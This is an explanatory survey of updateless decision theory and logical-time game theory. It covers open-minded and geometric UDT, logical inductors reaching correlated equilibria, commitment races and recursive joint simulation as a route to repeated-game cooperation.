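Open-minded updatelessness, which Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author proposed in 2023, lets an updateless agent revise its prior in some circumstances. In the original proposal, the agent may do so when it becomes aware of possibilities it had never considered or when it reflects on how one should choose a prior, but not in response to every observation. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the aim as combining the advantages of updating and not updating.

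*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* offers a simple condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent follows UDT using the probabilities it would have after updating on everything up to an earlier time f(t), where f grows without limit. This is close to policy selection, except that the agent updates on observations instead of days of calculation. The agent can keep paying in muggings that each use a new coin toss, but in the weekly mugging that reuses one toss, it eventually treats the result as settled and stops paying. Demski does not claim that rationality requires this condition. He uses it mainly to show that solving a decision problem with UDT assumes the agent has already learned which problem it faces.

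One objection is that such an agent is still dynamically inconsistent and has an incentive to rewrite itself. Demski replies that this matters only if the agent trusts its prior, and that a broad prior deserves little trust. Suppose people had to write down their own prior for a machine that follows UDT, and had narrowed it to two candidates, one disastrous by the standards of the other. They would want the machine to find out which candidate was right and act on the answer, rather than stay updateless about it.

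One critic answered that nobody can tell in advance which updates are safe, since Omega could also punish an agent for learning what its true prior is. Demski suggested accepting some fraction of the offers, to get part of the benefit of being updateless without paying forever. The critic pointed out that the agent would still have to choose between learning and commitment each time. Another commenter concluded that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless, and recommended being updateless about physics while learning about logic. In 2019 Demski leaned toward this view but was uncomfortable with dividing the two kinds of uncertainty so sharply.

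*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* draws a similar lesson, treating UDT as an extreme case in which consistency conflicts with learning. On a more modest view, an ordinary agent should become updateless only about particular problems it foresees. Such an agent would bind itself to pay if it expected Omega before computing the digit, but would have no reason to if it already knew the digit when it first heard of Omega.

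### When an updateless agent keeps its own rule

The objection that updating agents will want to rewrite themselves counts against updating only if updateless agents won't want to do the same. According to the 2024 essay, nobody had published a proof that they won't. In 2025, Demski and colleagues gave several proof sketches for agents with ordinary prior probabilities.

An agent using UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. For any policy that includes rewriting itself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting, so the two are equally good. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every choice in one enormous calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust a later decision that it cannot predict.

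UDT 1.0 makes each choice separately, so it may not trust its own later choices. The red and green buttons example shows that it might have reason to adopt UDT 1.1 instead. One theorem excludes these cases by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good by itself. A more ambitious theorem assumes the agent knows only that its later action will be whatever UDT 1.0 recommends. But it also assumes that each rewrite can change only one later choice, and that the agent values "whatever my rule picks" at least as highly as the best available action. Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is.

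The fairness assumption may also be too strong. A decision to program a machine to take some action might correlate with what other people decide, while the machine's decision a thousand years later might correlate with what other advanced machines decide. Since UDT judges actions by such correlations, the programmer could rationally prefer to fix the machine's action now. In discussion, Demski accepted that his approach has to assume such cases don't arise. The theorem rules them out by assuming that a self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as the same outward act together with the later choice it would force.

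None of these results applies to a logical inductor. An inductor's policy has to specify an action for every possible list of prices, and a sentence describing such a list is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction adds rules for the probabilities of these long sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that Bayesian Logical Induction and a few further conditions would be enough to prove a theorem about UDT 1.0.

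### A bargain between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes the idea of a revisable prior more definite. In its example, a machine gives a 50% chance to each of two hypotheses, that people value puppies or that they value rainbows, and will soon find out which is true. Filling the world with puppies is worth 90 if people value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The expected values under the prior depend on whether the utility under each hypothesis counts only what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true, or gives equal weight to what the machine would do in the other world.

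| Policy | Cares about its own world | Cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first case the machine learns what people value and acts on it, even though it follows UDT. In the second it makes rainbows whatever it learns. A hypothesis can assign value to events in the other world without implying that the other world is real. For instance, it can assign value to what happens in a simulation or a mathematical description of that world.

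Demski proposes treating the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they reach no agreement, the machine follows the policy of an agent who updates, which here means making what people value. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback. This is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed for two people dividing the benefits of cooperation. In the second case neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the machine keeps to the fallback and doesn't make only rainbows.

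One commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer in the second case, because rainbows take fewer resources to make and there is no point in finding out which world is real if it makes no difference to the values under either hypothesis. Demski replied that people have true values, even if they don't know what they are, and that the bargain is guaranteed to serve those values at least as well as a machine that updates would. The bargain gives up some expected utility under the stated prior to protect against ignoring the truth altogether, so the commenter's objection holds if that prior is the right standard.

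The formula also has technical faults. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, any policy that scores better under one scores worse under the other, so the product cannot rise above zero and the rule ignores improvements under all the other hypotheses. Another reader noticed that a policy that scores much worse under two hypotheses gives a large positive product, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The rule therefore has to exclude policies that score below the fallback for any hypothesis.

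In counterfactual mugging, the rule's answer depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. Suppose "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" are separate hypotheses. Under the first, paying leaves the agent 100 dollars worse off than the fallback of refusing, so the agent refuses. If Omega also made the reverse offer on the same digit, asking for 100 dollars when it is even and paying 10,000 when it is odd, a policy of paying would gain 9,900 dollars under each hypothesis, and the agent would pay. But if a single hypothesis covers both possibilities for the digit, paying gains 4,950 dollars on average even with the original offer alone, so the agent pays. Someone still has to decide which facts the agent should be updateless about, and in this theory they do so by choosing how to divide the prior.

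## The argument that every game is a repeated game

Most of the agents described so far learn the value of their actions over many rounds, but a game played once gives them no earlier rounds to learn from. Demski (2018), in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games*, argues that an agent can learn instead from simpler versions of the game, which have logically determined outcomes whether or not anyone plays them. He concludes that every game is in effect a repeated game.

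### Logical time

Logical time is an informal ordering of computations in which a computation comes later than any whose result it depends on. Suppose a chess player considers moving a bishop, plays out the rest of the game in her head, finds that she loses, and decides against the move. Demski describes the actual game as later in logical time than the imagined one because the actual game depends on how the imagined one came out.

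Logical order can differ from the order in which events happen. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box before the agent chooses. But if the predictor works by running the agent's program, its forecast depends on what the agent chooses, so the forecast is logically later than the choice. Two agents who try to predict each other are competing to be logically later. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds to the other's actual strategy, as if each came after the other. Demski leaves open whether such a loop makes sense.

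His other example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the traveller will pay on arrival. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so he will refuse if he considers only the effects of his actions. A driver who foresees this leaves him in the desert. In Demski's version the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for his work on facial expressions. Ekman has never met this traveller, but he has met many other people, and the traveller's mind works enough like theirs that Ekman can tell from his face whether he will pay. Demski attributes this similarity to a much earlier logical fact, which governs how people's expressions relate to what they later do. Ekman can therefore predict what the traveller will do without working through his reasoning step by step.

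One way to make the ordering more definite is to imagine a program that proves every theorem, shortest proofs first, and to define a theorem's logical time as the moment the program proves it. If proving what an agent will do takes 10,000 lines from the agent's own axioms but only 500 from a predictor's stronger axioms, the forecast seems to the agent to come before its choice and to be beyond its influence. An outsider can see that the forecast depends on the choice, and that agents who act as if they controlled the forecast do better. In this model, a computation can be later by using longer proofs or stronger axioms.

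For a logical inductor, thinking for longer amounts to much the same thing as using stronger axioms, because the inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. An inductor at an early stage can also forecast the choice of an agent that thinks for much longer, as long as the agent has settled into a reliable pattern, though the forecast can be wrong. The agent's choice always adds a little information, so the forecast and the choice never form a perfect loop.

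Demski calls logical time an "intuition pump", asks readers not to take it too seriously, and says that it adds nothing formally to an account of logical counterfactuals. When a reader suggested the name "functional time", he preferred to keep "logical" because it brings out the paradox that logical truths are timeless, yet any system of proof has to derive them in some order. It is clear which program is later when one runs the other, but nobody has defined which of two agents is later, or whether either is, when they merely resemble each other.

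### From instances to a history

The argument from logical time to repeated games has four steps:

1. To forecast a game, an agent looks at similar games that it can work out. These include smaller games, and the same game between players who have had less time to think.
2. The outcomes of those games are logically earlier than the agent's own move, so they can serve as a history.
3. The agent can use a strategy that depends on this history, and so can its opponent.
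4. Strategies for repeated games, such as tit-for-tat, are therefore available in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents who use them can cooperate.

The claim about forecasting fits logical inductors well. An inductor given more computing time for one question spends much of it on other questions, and the results determine which traders gain influence over its prices. It can learn from many versions of the game without literally playing it many times.

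A hypothetical series of levels shows how tit-for-tat would work. At level 0 the players have no time to think. At each higher level they have just enough time to work out what happens one level below. The game they actually play is at level 1,000. A tit-for-tat player cooperates at level 0, and at every other level it copies the move its opponent made one level below. The table gives the tit-for-tat player's move first, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

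| Level | Against tit-for-tat | Against a player who always defects | Against a player who defects only at level 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | C, D | C, C |
| 1 | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| 999 | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| 1,000 (the actual game) | C, C | D, D | C, D |
| Actual payoff to tit-for-tat | 3 | 1 | 0 |

This version of tit-for-tat does better than the ordinary one against a player who always defects, because the round it loses before retaliating is imaginary rather than real. But if an opponent cooperates at every level below 1,000 and then defects at level 1,000, tit-for-tat still cooperates, and the opponent gets 5 in the only game with real payoffs.

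### What could replace a later payoff

In an ordinary repeated game, defecting against grim trigger gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so a player who cares enough about the future cooperates. At level 1,000 there are no later rounds, so defecting leads to no later loss. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) lists this among the differences between repeated games and games in which players predict each other. Players in a repeated game receive a reward at every step, while players who predict each other receive only one, at the end, when they choose their actual moves.

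Players at lower levels have no reason to cooperate even if they care about the outcome. If each cares about the payoff at its own level, what happens at higher levels can't affect that payoff, so each has the same reason to defect. If they all care only about level 1,000, backward induction applies. A player at level 1,000 gains by defecting whatever happened below, so cooperation at level 999 doesn't give that player a reason to cooperate. With a history, a player can make its move depend on the past, but the history doesn't by itself make cooperating worthwhile.

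Not knowing which level counts would be one way to do this. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, described a game of this kind in a 2019 discussion with Demski. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input. Each program must always have an answer ready, either "cooperate" or "defect". After every step of computation there is a fixed chance that the run stops, and the answers at that moment become the players' moves. A program can play a form of tit-for-tat by starting with "cooperate", simulating the other program, and copying its answers as they appear.

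If the run continues after each step with probability δ, the expected payoff is an average over all steps, with later steps discounted by δ as in a repeated game. If each program sees the other's answer after one step, tit-for-tat deters defection when δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as before. If a change of answer takes 100 steps to reach the other program, δ¹⁰⁰ must be at least 2/3, so the chance of stopping can be no more than about 0.4% per step. Only one pair of answers determines the payoffs, but it could be any pair, so a program that defects early risks the run continuing until the other retaliates. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) proves an equivalence with repeated games for players who watch simulations of their game together. In the table, by contrast, the players know that level 1,000 is the actual game.

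A player also has a reason to cooperate if the other player's move depends on its own. Suppose Ann is at level 1,000, and Bob has slightly more time, which he uses to work out Ann's move and copy it. Ann then gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so she should cooperate. But nobody works out Bob's move before choosing, so Bob could get 5 by defecting while she cooperates. If Ann can tell that Bob will do this, she no longer has this reason to cooperate.

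The logical connection between twins gives them a reason to cooperate that does not require either player to come later. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate even with an opponent who is guaranteed to match the agent's action only 90% of the time.

This reason to cooperate doesn't depend on any history, and a history can even undermine it. If an agent has studied so many instances that it is already sure its opponent will cooperate, its own choice gives it no further evidence about the opponent. If it then calculates expected utility conditional on each action, it gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. The same thing happened in Newcomb's problem to the evidential agent that had access to everything the prediction depended on.

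### Where logical inductors end up

Demski concedes that agents who choose using a logical inductor's expectations do not use the history in the way his argument suggests. They learn from all the nearby copies of the game but consider only the utility of the current decision. As a result, they more or less converge to correlated equilibria of the single game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection, so each agent gets 1 instead of 3. Demski finds it paradoxical that considering only the current decision leads to a worse outcome even for that decision. He adds that asymptotic decision theory does better, though it had produced no satisfying results about games by 2018.

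The supporting proof is in *Logical inductors converge to correlated equilibria kinda*. It adapts a 1997 argument by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra about players with calibrated forecasts. Several inductors of similar strength play the same game every day, each taking the action with the highest expected utility except on rare days of exploration. The proof groups the days on which an inductor's forecasts were nearly the same. (The groups have to overlap gradually, because traders can't respond to sharp boundaries.) It then combines three facts:

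- An inductor almost never takes an action on days when its forecast makes another action better.
- Because logical inductors are calibrated, the other players' actual behaviour within each group of days matches the forecast closely.
- If an action is a best reply to each of several forecasts, it is also a best reply to their average, because expected payoffs are averages too.

In Chicken with the earlier payoffs, swerving is better whenever the other driver goes straight with a probability above 1/3. Suppose a driver swerves on some days when its forecast for "straight" is 60% and on equally many days when it is 90%. On the days it swerves, the other driver goes straight 75% of the time. Swerving then earns 3 on average, while going straight would have earned 1.75. So the driver couldn't have gained by going straight on all those days instead. If the same holds for every action and every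 player, the long-run frequencies form a correlated equilibrium, with each player's forecasts serving as its private signal. The frequencies may not converge, but any pattern they keep returning to, ever more closely, is a correlated equilibrium.

The result requires that, in the limit, a player's own move give it no information about the others' moves. The post shows how the result can fail without this condition, using a game between a weak inductor and a much stronger one. Each picks heads or tails. The weak player wants to differ and the strong one wants to match, but the weak player gets a tiny amount, say 0.01, if both pick heads. The strong player can work out which action the weak one values most, but not when it will explore, so it matches whatever the weak player usually does. The weak player therefore does best by nearly always picking heads and getting 0.01. This is not a correlated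 equilibrium, since the weak player would gain by switching to tails if the strong one kept playing heads. It stays with heads because it has learned that if it picked tails, the strong player would almost certainly pick tails too.

A commenter asked whether anyone had proved that the condition holds in any non-trivial case, for example between perfectly symmetrical players. It fails for two copies of one program that receive the same prices and explore on the same days, because each one's move is then conclusive evidence about the other's. An agent that conditions on its own action would cooperate in that case, as the twins do. The theorem therefore shows only that agents of this kind defect when their choices give them no new evidence about each other.

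Players don't need much sophistication to converge to correlated equilibria either. In *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell proved convergence for players who do no logical reasoning. These players switch from their current action to another with a probability proportional to how much they regret not having used it in the past.

Nash equilibria are a special case of correlated equilibria, and inductors might reach others. The post gives an example from the game of chicken. Driver A has a rich trader that makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and driver B has one that does the same on odd-numbered days. A goes straight on even days and B on odd days, and each learns to swerve on the other's days. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because a driver who explores by going straight on the other's day crashes.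 With the earlier payoffs, each driver averages 4.5. The resulting frequencies match none of the three Nash equilibria of a single game, though the alternation is an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. According to the post, the example is contrived and there is no proof that such patterns are typical.

The proof about inductors uses repeated play only as a source of data for forecasts. Its agents never consider that today's move might change what the others do tomorrow, so they lack the usual reason to play tit-for-tat. This need not lead to defection, as Oesterheld and colleagues' folk theorem for equally short-sighted agents shows.

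### Teaching, learning and memory

A tit-for-tat player responds to its opponent and also shapes the opponent's incentives. Demski takes this point from *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, by Yoav Shoham and co-authors, which describes how hard it is to separate learning from teaching. Demski complains that researchers in multi-agent learning usually avoid this difficulty. They study players who meet repeatedly but ask only whether the players learn an equilibrium of the single game, so nobody is supposed to teach.

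Ignoring the chance to teach is sometimes sensible. Economists treat short-sighted play as reasonable when players are drawn at random from a large population and see only their own matches, because a player is unlikely to meet the same opponent, or anyone influenced by that opponent, for a long time. Imagined instances of a game may or may not resemble this case. Each player's conduct at lower levels has a strong influence if an opponent studies this particular pair of players there, but it hardly matters if the opponent generalises from thousands of loosely similar games between other agents, and tit-for-tat then teaches almost nothing.

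Even where teaching is possible, the folk theorem does not determine what the players will teach each other. Demski argues that playing the whole repeated game over and over does not create a higher-level game in which they could learn the best strategy for it. Players who remember earlier series are simply playing a longer one, and players who forget them can't learn from them.

One reader, migueltorrescosta, objected that players could learn without this kind of memory. They would update their estimates from round to round, but their strategies could not refer to earlier rounds. Repetition would then teach them how to play the single game, and tit-for-tat would be impossible. Demski replied that a rule for learning can contain a strategy of its own. In chicken, for example, a learner could go straight for a while to see whether the other driver learns to swerve, and then settle on "always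 go straight". That strategy does not refer to earlier rounds, but the learner arrived at it by influencing its opponent. He also asked what real situation this restriction was meant to describe.

Another reader, dranorter, thought there was something right about the restriction. An agent might work out exactly what its opponent will do but refuse to look at parts of the result. Imagined play is meant to show what would happen if the agent acted in various ways, and for some games it may be best to reset the opponent's memory now and then. But memory can be limited in endless ways, and dranorter expected the result to be messy and to lack well-defined rounds, though it would at least look more like logical time.

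JenniferRM compared imagined play to choosing a martial art. Someone with limited time to train watches a big tournament, notices that grapplers often win, and trains as a grappler. In the actual fight they rely on their reflexes and hardly reconsider. Similarly, a player could imagine many versions of a repeated game, pick the strategy that does best and stick to it. This is a workable use of imagined rounds, but the player still has to decide how to score them. Tit-for-tat does well in tournaments that add up the payoffs of all rounds. If only a known last round counted, a strategy that played tit-for-tat until that round and then defected would do better.

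### Whether the players share a history

In an actual repeated game, both players see the same earlier rounds, but players who imagine those rounds may imagine different ones. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* describes mutual prediction as two separate recursions, which can have different lengths. Its model also makes a player's move depend only on the move that player predicts for the opponent. This rules out strategies such as win-stay, lose-shift, in which a player repeats its last move if the result was good and changes it otherwise, because the player would also have to know its own last move.

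Suppose two tit-for-tat players, Ann and Bob, each consult a series of smaller games. Ann's series ends with mutual cooperation. Bob has chosen slightly different games, and his series ends with a defection by a player he takes to be like Ann. Ann cooperates and Bob defects, although both follow the same rule. In a real repeated game, Ann would discover the misunderstanding and could try to repair it in the next round, but in a single game they have no chance to compare histories.

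Dranorter explains the problem using the hitchhiker example. Ekman has just caught the traveller, who wants another chance, in a lie. Repeating the promise is useless, because the traveller is still the person who had to lie a moment ago. He needs to show that he has learned from logically earlier versions of the encounter. In one, a traveller got a ride and didn't pay. In a later one, Ekman had learned from this and left the traveller to die. The traveller also has to show that he won't reason his way out of paying during the drive, when he will have plenty of time to think.

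This would be easier if both men imagined the same series of encounters and knew it. The traveller could then mention an agreed detail to prove who he is, as old acquaintances do by recalling a shared event. Dranorter points out that agents may be unable to agree on an imaginary history and may have no incentive to. An honest traveller wants a history that links keeping promises with being rescued, but a dishonest traveller would gladly imitate the signs of having learned from it.

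### Real rounds in place of imagined ones

Kosoy and Demski discussed whether imagined rounds are needed at all. Kosoy argued that an agent has to learn whatever it knows about a problem, including how the predictor behaves, and that learning normally takes a sequence of experiences. She therefore thought Newcomb's problem should be studied as a series of real encounters. For games between agents that can read each other's programs, she would study a population of learners paired for single games, so that they learn from experience what different kinds of programs do. She worried that without such a sequence, we end up with philosophical questions that make no sense.

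Demski agreed that the theorist should describe a decision problem as a sequence, since no learner can be expected to do well in every single case. But he did not want the agent to be given the sequence, because choosing which situations count as similar is a large part of the problem. An agent that knows the rules of chess should be able to improve by thinking, without a trainer arranging thousands of real games. Kosoy replied that the agent still needs experience to learn the rules. Demski accepted this and said he meant an agent with enough experience to know the rules but too little to play well.

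They tested their views on the version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking one box costs $1,000 now and gains $1,000,000 at the next meeting. Taking one box is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives the next meeting more than 0.1% of the weight it gives this one. But backward induction from a foreseeable last meeting may remove this incentive, and real repetition doesn't help an agent who meets such a predictor only once.

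For a single meeting with the predictor, Demski proposes an agent that spends the first part of its thinking time on small problems of the same kind, trying in each only to maximize its score on that problem. It may notice that deciding early improves its score when a predictor can follow only the early part of its thinking. It could then commit to one box in the actual problem while the predictor can still see the commitment. If it notices too late, its best option is probably to take both boxes.

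Kosoy answered that a learner could acquire the same habit from real encounters. Her agent chooses which programs to run. It can learn from experience that if it avoids programs that take too much computation for the predictor to simulate, and then takes one box, the predictor will have foreseen that choice. Both expected a good agent to make itself predictable, but they disagreed about how it would learn to. Demski's approach has the advantage in situations that an agent meets only once, but it still needs an account of how the agent recognises the relevant imagined problems. Kosoy's makes it much clearer what the agent learns from.

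Neither Demski nor Kosoy had a solution for two equally capable agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Kosoy called this kind of cooperation the one class of problems she was really unsure about. Demski knew of a strategy for real repeated games, similar to win-stay, lose-shift. If all players use it, they reach outcomes that can't be improved for everyone at once. But the strategy needs a definite sequence of past rounds, which an agent based on a logical inductor doesn't have, because it generalises from any situation that seems similar enough. Demski didn't know how to extend the result to such agents.

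### Commitment races

Being logically later helps an agent predict the other, but in chicken a driver wants to be earlier, for example by throwing away the steering wheel before the other has decided. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that agents who learn about each other by thinking can end up racing to commit. Coming first in this race doesn't mean acting earlier in time, because each agent gradually learns about the other while making choices, and its choices at any point yield to the commitments it has learned about so far.

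Suppose one driver decides irrevocably to go straight after ten steps of thought, while the other thinks for a thousand steps. The second driver works out what the first will do and swerves, so it gets the worse outcome because it thought longer. If both drivers decide to go straight after ten steps, they crash and get 0 each, although they could have had 6 each by swerving. Imagined rounds may make this worse. A driver who tries to teach the other to swerve loses out in every real crash but loses nothing in an imagined one, so neither driver has much reason to give in before the actual game.

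Kokotajlo considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their incentives came about. Such agents make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. He notes that repetition and reputation don't always prevent this, because by the folk theorem repeated games have many equilibria for players to fight over. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, whoever commits first could insist on the equilibrium in which it defects every second round while the other always cooperates. Even if every game were a repeated game, players could still race to choose the equilibrium.

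Even agents that commit only to resisting unfair demands may clash. Kokotajlo imagines one agent that regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and another that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and the first agent has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each agent 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67. If the first insists on 50 and the second on 67, each sees the other as a bully and carries out its threat.

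Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to avoid such disasters by choosing better commitments, because they have to decide before they have thought enough to see the disasters coming. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns and a pot grows as long as neither takes it, but each wants to take it just before the other does. He answers the objection that serious threats are fairly rare among people by saying that people can't easily bind themselves, whereas a program can alter its own code. He describes his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held, and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

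Becoming updateless does not solve the problem, since it amounts to making many commitments at once, and agents have a strong incentive to do so early. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggests that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments. They would be stuck with early beliefs that later learning can't correct, and would fail to coordinate more often.

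*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay, agrees that two agents who commit to severe threats without looking at each other would destroy each other, but disputes that they are under so much pressure to commit quickly. *Boomerang* proposes a protocol to relieve the pressure. Commitments become binding only after a compulsory delay. When the delay ends, each agent confirms or withdraws its commitment, and may make that choice depend on what the others have decided. Two drivers who both announced they would go straight could then withdraw before crashing. The protocol is meant for only some commitment races, and it can't help a driver whose opponent threw away the steering wheel before agreeing to the protocol.

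## When joint simulation makes one game equivalent to a repeated game

In the last section's series of levels, a player could defect safely because everyone knew that level 1,000 was the actual game. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer describe a set-up in which no player knows which level is the actual game, and prove that a one-shot game played this way is equivalent to a repeated game. The players are computer programs, so a machine can run copies of them and show the players what their copies do.

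A single ordinary simulation is not enough to make a one-shot game equivalent to a repeated game. Suppose a computer simulates two programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs watch the simulation, and then they make their actual moves, which alone determine the payoffs. A program can follow a rule such as "cooperate if the other program cooperated in the simulation". But the simulated programs have no simulation to watch, so a program that has watched one can infer that it is real. Its actual move can no longer influence the other program, so it does better by defecting, whatever the simulation showed. The set-up amounts to playing the Prisoner's Dilemma twice with only the second round counting, and the real players defect in every equilibrium.

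### A device that sometimes refuses

The remedy is to give the simulated players a simulation device too. Before each game, the device simulates the whole set-up with probability p (say, 0.99). If it does, the players watch the simulation together, including any simulations inside it, and then move. If it doesn't, they have to move immediately. The chain of simulations ends the first time a device doesn't run one, so it doesn't go on forever.

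Suppose the device runs a simulation for the real players and another for the players in that simulation, but none for the players in the second. There are then three pairs of players. The deepest pair moves first, having seen nothing. The pair above sees those moves and makes its own. The real players see the results of both simulations before they move. In the example below, Ann follows grim trigger, so she cooperates until she sees a defection. Bob does the same, except that he defects after seeing exactly one result.

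| Pair | Results it has seen (Ann's move first) | Its moves | Matching round of a repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest simulation | none | C, C | 1 |
| Simulation the real players watch | C, C | C, D | 2 |
| Real players | C, C and then C, D | D, D | 3 |

Bob defects in a simulation, so he gains nothing from it. The real Ann sees his defection and defects, and both real players get 1 instead of 3. If the device had refused one step earlier, the middle pair would have been the real one, and Bob would have got 5.

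The deepest simulated game starts last but finishes first, so it is the earliest in logical time. The ordering is exact here because each game contains all the logically earlier ones. A pair of players that has seen two results knows that two games lie below it, but not whether a game above is simulating it.

### Why the two games are equivalent

Two games are strategically equivalent if any combination of strategies gives each player the same expected payoff in both. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* proves that, for any game with finitely many actions and any number of players, and for any p below 1, the version with the device is strategically equivalent to the infinitely repeated game with discount factor p. The equivalence requires multiplying the repeated game's payoffs by 1 − p, so that a player who gets 3 in every round has a total of 3.

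The proof uses an intermediate game in which the players repeat the original game. After each round, there is another with probability p, and only the last round's payoffs count. The players see all earlier results but don't know which round is the last.

The first step is to show that the version with the device matches this intermediate game, with the deepest simulation as round 1 and reality as the last round. In both games, a strategy is a rule for what to do after each possible list of earlier results. Both have k rounds with probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p), since the device has to allow k − 1 simulations and then block the next one. The device settles the number of rounds before anyone moves, while the intermediate game settles it between rounds. This difference in timing doesn't matter because the players' moves never affect the number of rounds and no player learns it early. So the same strategies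 produce each list of results with the same probability in both games, and the last result on the list determines the payoffs.

The second step compares the intermediate game with the infinitely repeated one. In the intermediate game, the payoff of round k counts only if that round is the last, which has probability pᵏ⁻¹(1 − p). The repeated game discounts the payoff of round k by pᵏ⁻¹ and then multiplies it by 1 − p, which gives the same weight. If p is 0.9, the first three rounds have weights of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 in both games.

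The one-shot game with the device has to match the repeated game only in expected payoffs. Suppose two players take turns exploiting each other, and p is 0.99. In the infinitely repeated game, the player who exploits in odd-numbered rounds gets a total of about 2.51 for certain. With the device, this player gets 5 if reality turns out to be an odd-numbered round, which happens about 50.3% of the time, and 0 otherwise, so the expected payoff is again about 2.51. The theorem therefore requires payoffs that already reflect how the players feel about risk. If the payoffs were in dollars and the players disliked gambling, they might accept the certain payoffs of the repeated game but reject the gamble.

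Equivalent games have the same equilibria, so the folk theorem also applies to the version with the device. The requirement that players care enough about the future becomes the requirement that p is high enough.

### Grim trigger with simulated rounds

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose that both players follow grim trigger and that one of them, having seen only cooperation so far, considers defecting. The player is real with probability 1 − p, in which case defecting yields 5. With probability p the player is simulated. The players above will then see the defection and defect in turn, all the way up to reality, where each gets 1. The expected payoff of defecting is therefore

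5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p,

compared with 3 for cooperating. Cooperation is at least as good if p is 0.5 or more, which is also the threshold for the discount factor in the ordinary repeated game. A player who has already seen a defection expects everyone above to defect whatever it does, so it defects too, and the threat is credible.

At p = 0.99, defecting is worth only 1.04. The device runs p / (1 − p) simulations on average, which is 99 here. At the threshold of p = 0.5, it averages one simulation and runs none half the time. A random number of simulations averaging one can therefore sustain cooperation, even though a single guaranteed simulation cannot. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if p is at least 2/3, which means an average of at least two simulations.

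This reason to cooperate differs from the twins' reason in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Under EDT, a twin cooperates because its choice is evidence about what the other twin will do. With the device, a player cooperates because the other player may be about to watch its choice, and defecting would then cause the other player to defect in reality. A causal decision theorist can accept this argument without changing their mind about Newcomb's problem. The players also don't have to resemble each other.

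The device is somewhat like the signals in a correlated equilibrium, since it runs a random number of simulations and everyone sees the results. Unlike those signals, it can produce cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because a simulated player's move becomes part of what the real players see.

### What a player should believe about being simulated

The theorem compares strategies before anyone plays. During the game, a player has seen some number of results and has to decide how likely the player is to be real. Philosophers disagree about beliefs of this kind, mainly because of the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) quotes the problem from a 2000 paper by Adam Elga. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her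 forget it. The problem is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes.

Some say 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake at least once. Others say 1/3, because a heads waking is one of three equally likely wakings. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) extends both answers to general rules. Generalised thirding divides the probability of each moment by the expected number of moments the player can't tell apart from it. Each of Beauty's three possible wakings has probability 1/2, and she expects 1.5 wakings, so each gets 1/3. Generalised double halfing keeps the original odds of heads and tails, then splits the probability of tails equally between its two wakings.

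The disagreement arises because Beauty can go through the same situation twice without knowing it, which game theorists call absentmindedness. Players with the device are also absentminded while they wait to learn how many simulations will run below them. A player may wait at several levels of the same run, with no memory of the levels above. If p is 0.99, generalised thirding gives such a player a 1% chance of being real, while generalised double halfing gives a chance of about 4.7%.

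By the time players have to move, however, they know how many results they have seen. At most one pair in any run has seen exactly m results, so no player makes the same choice twice and ordinary conditional probability applies. A player who has seen m results knows that the run has at least m + 1 rounds, which has probability pᵐ. The player is n levels below reality if the run has exactly n + m + 1 rounds, which has probability pⁿ⁺ᵐ(1 − p). Dividing the second number by the first gives

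pⁿ(1 − p).

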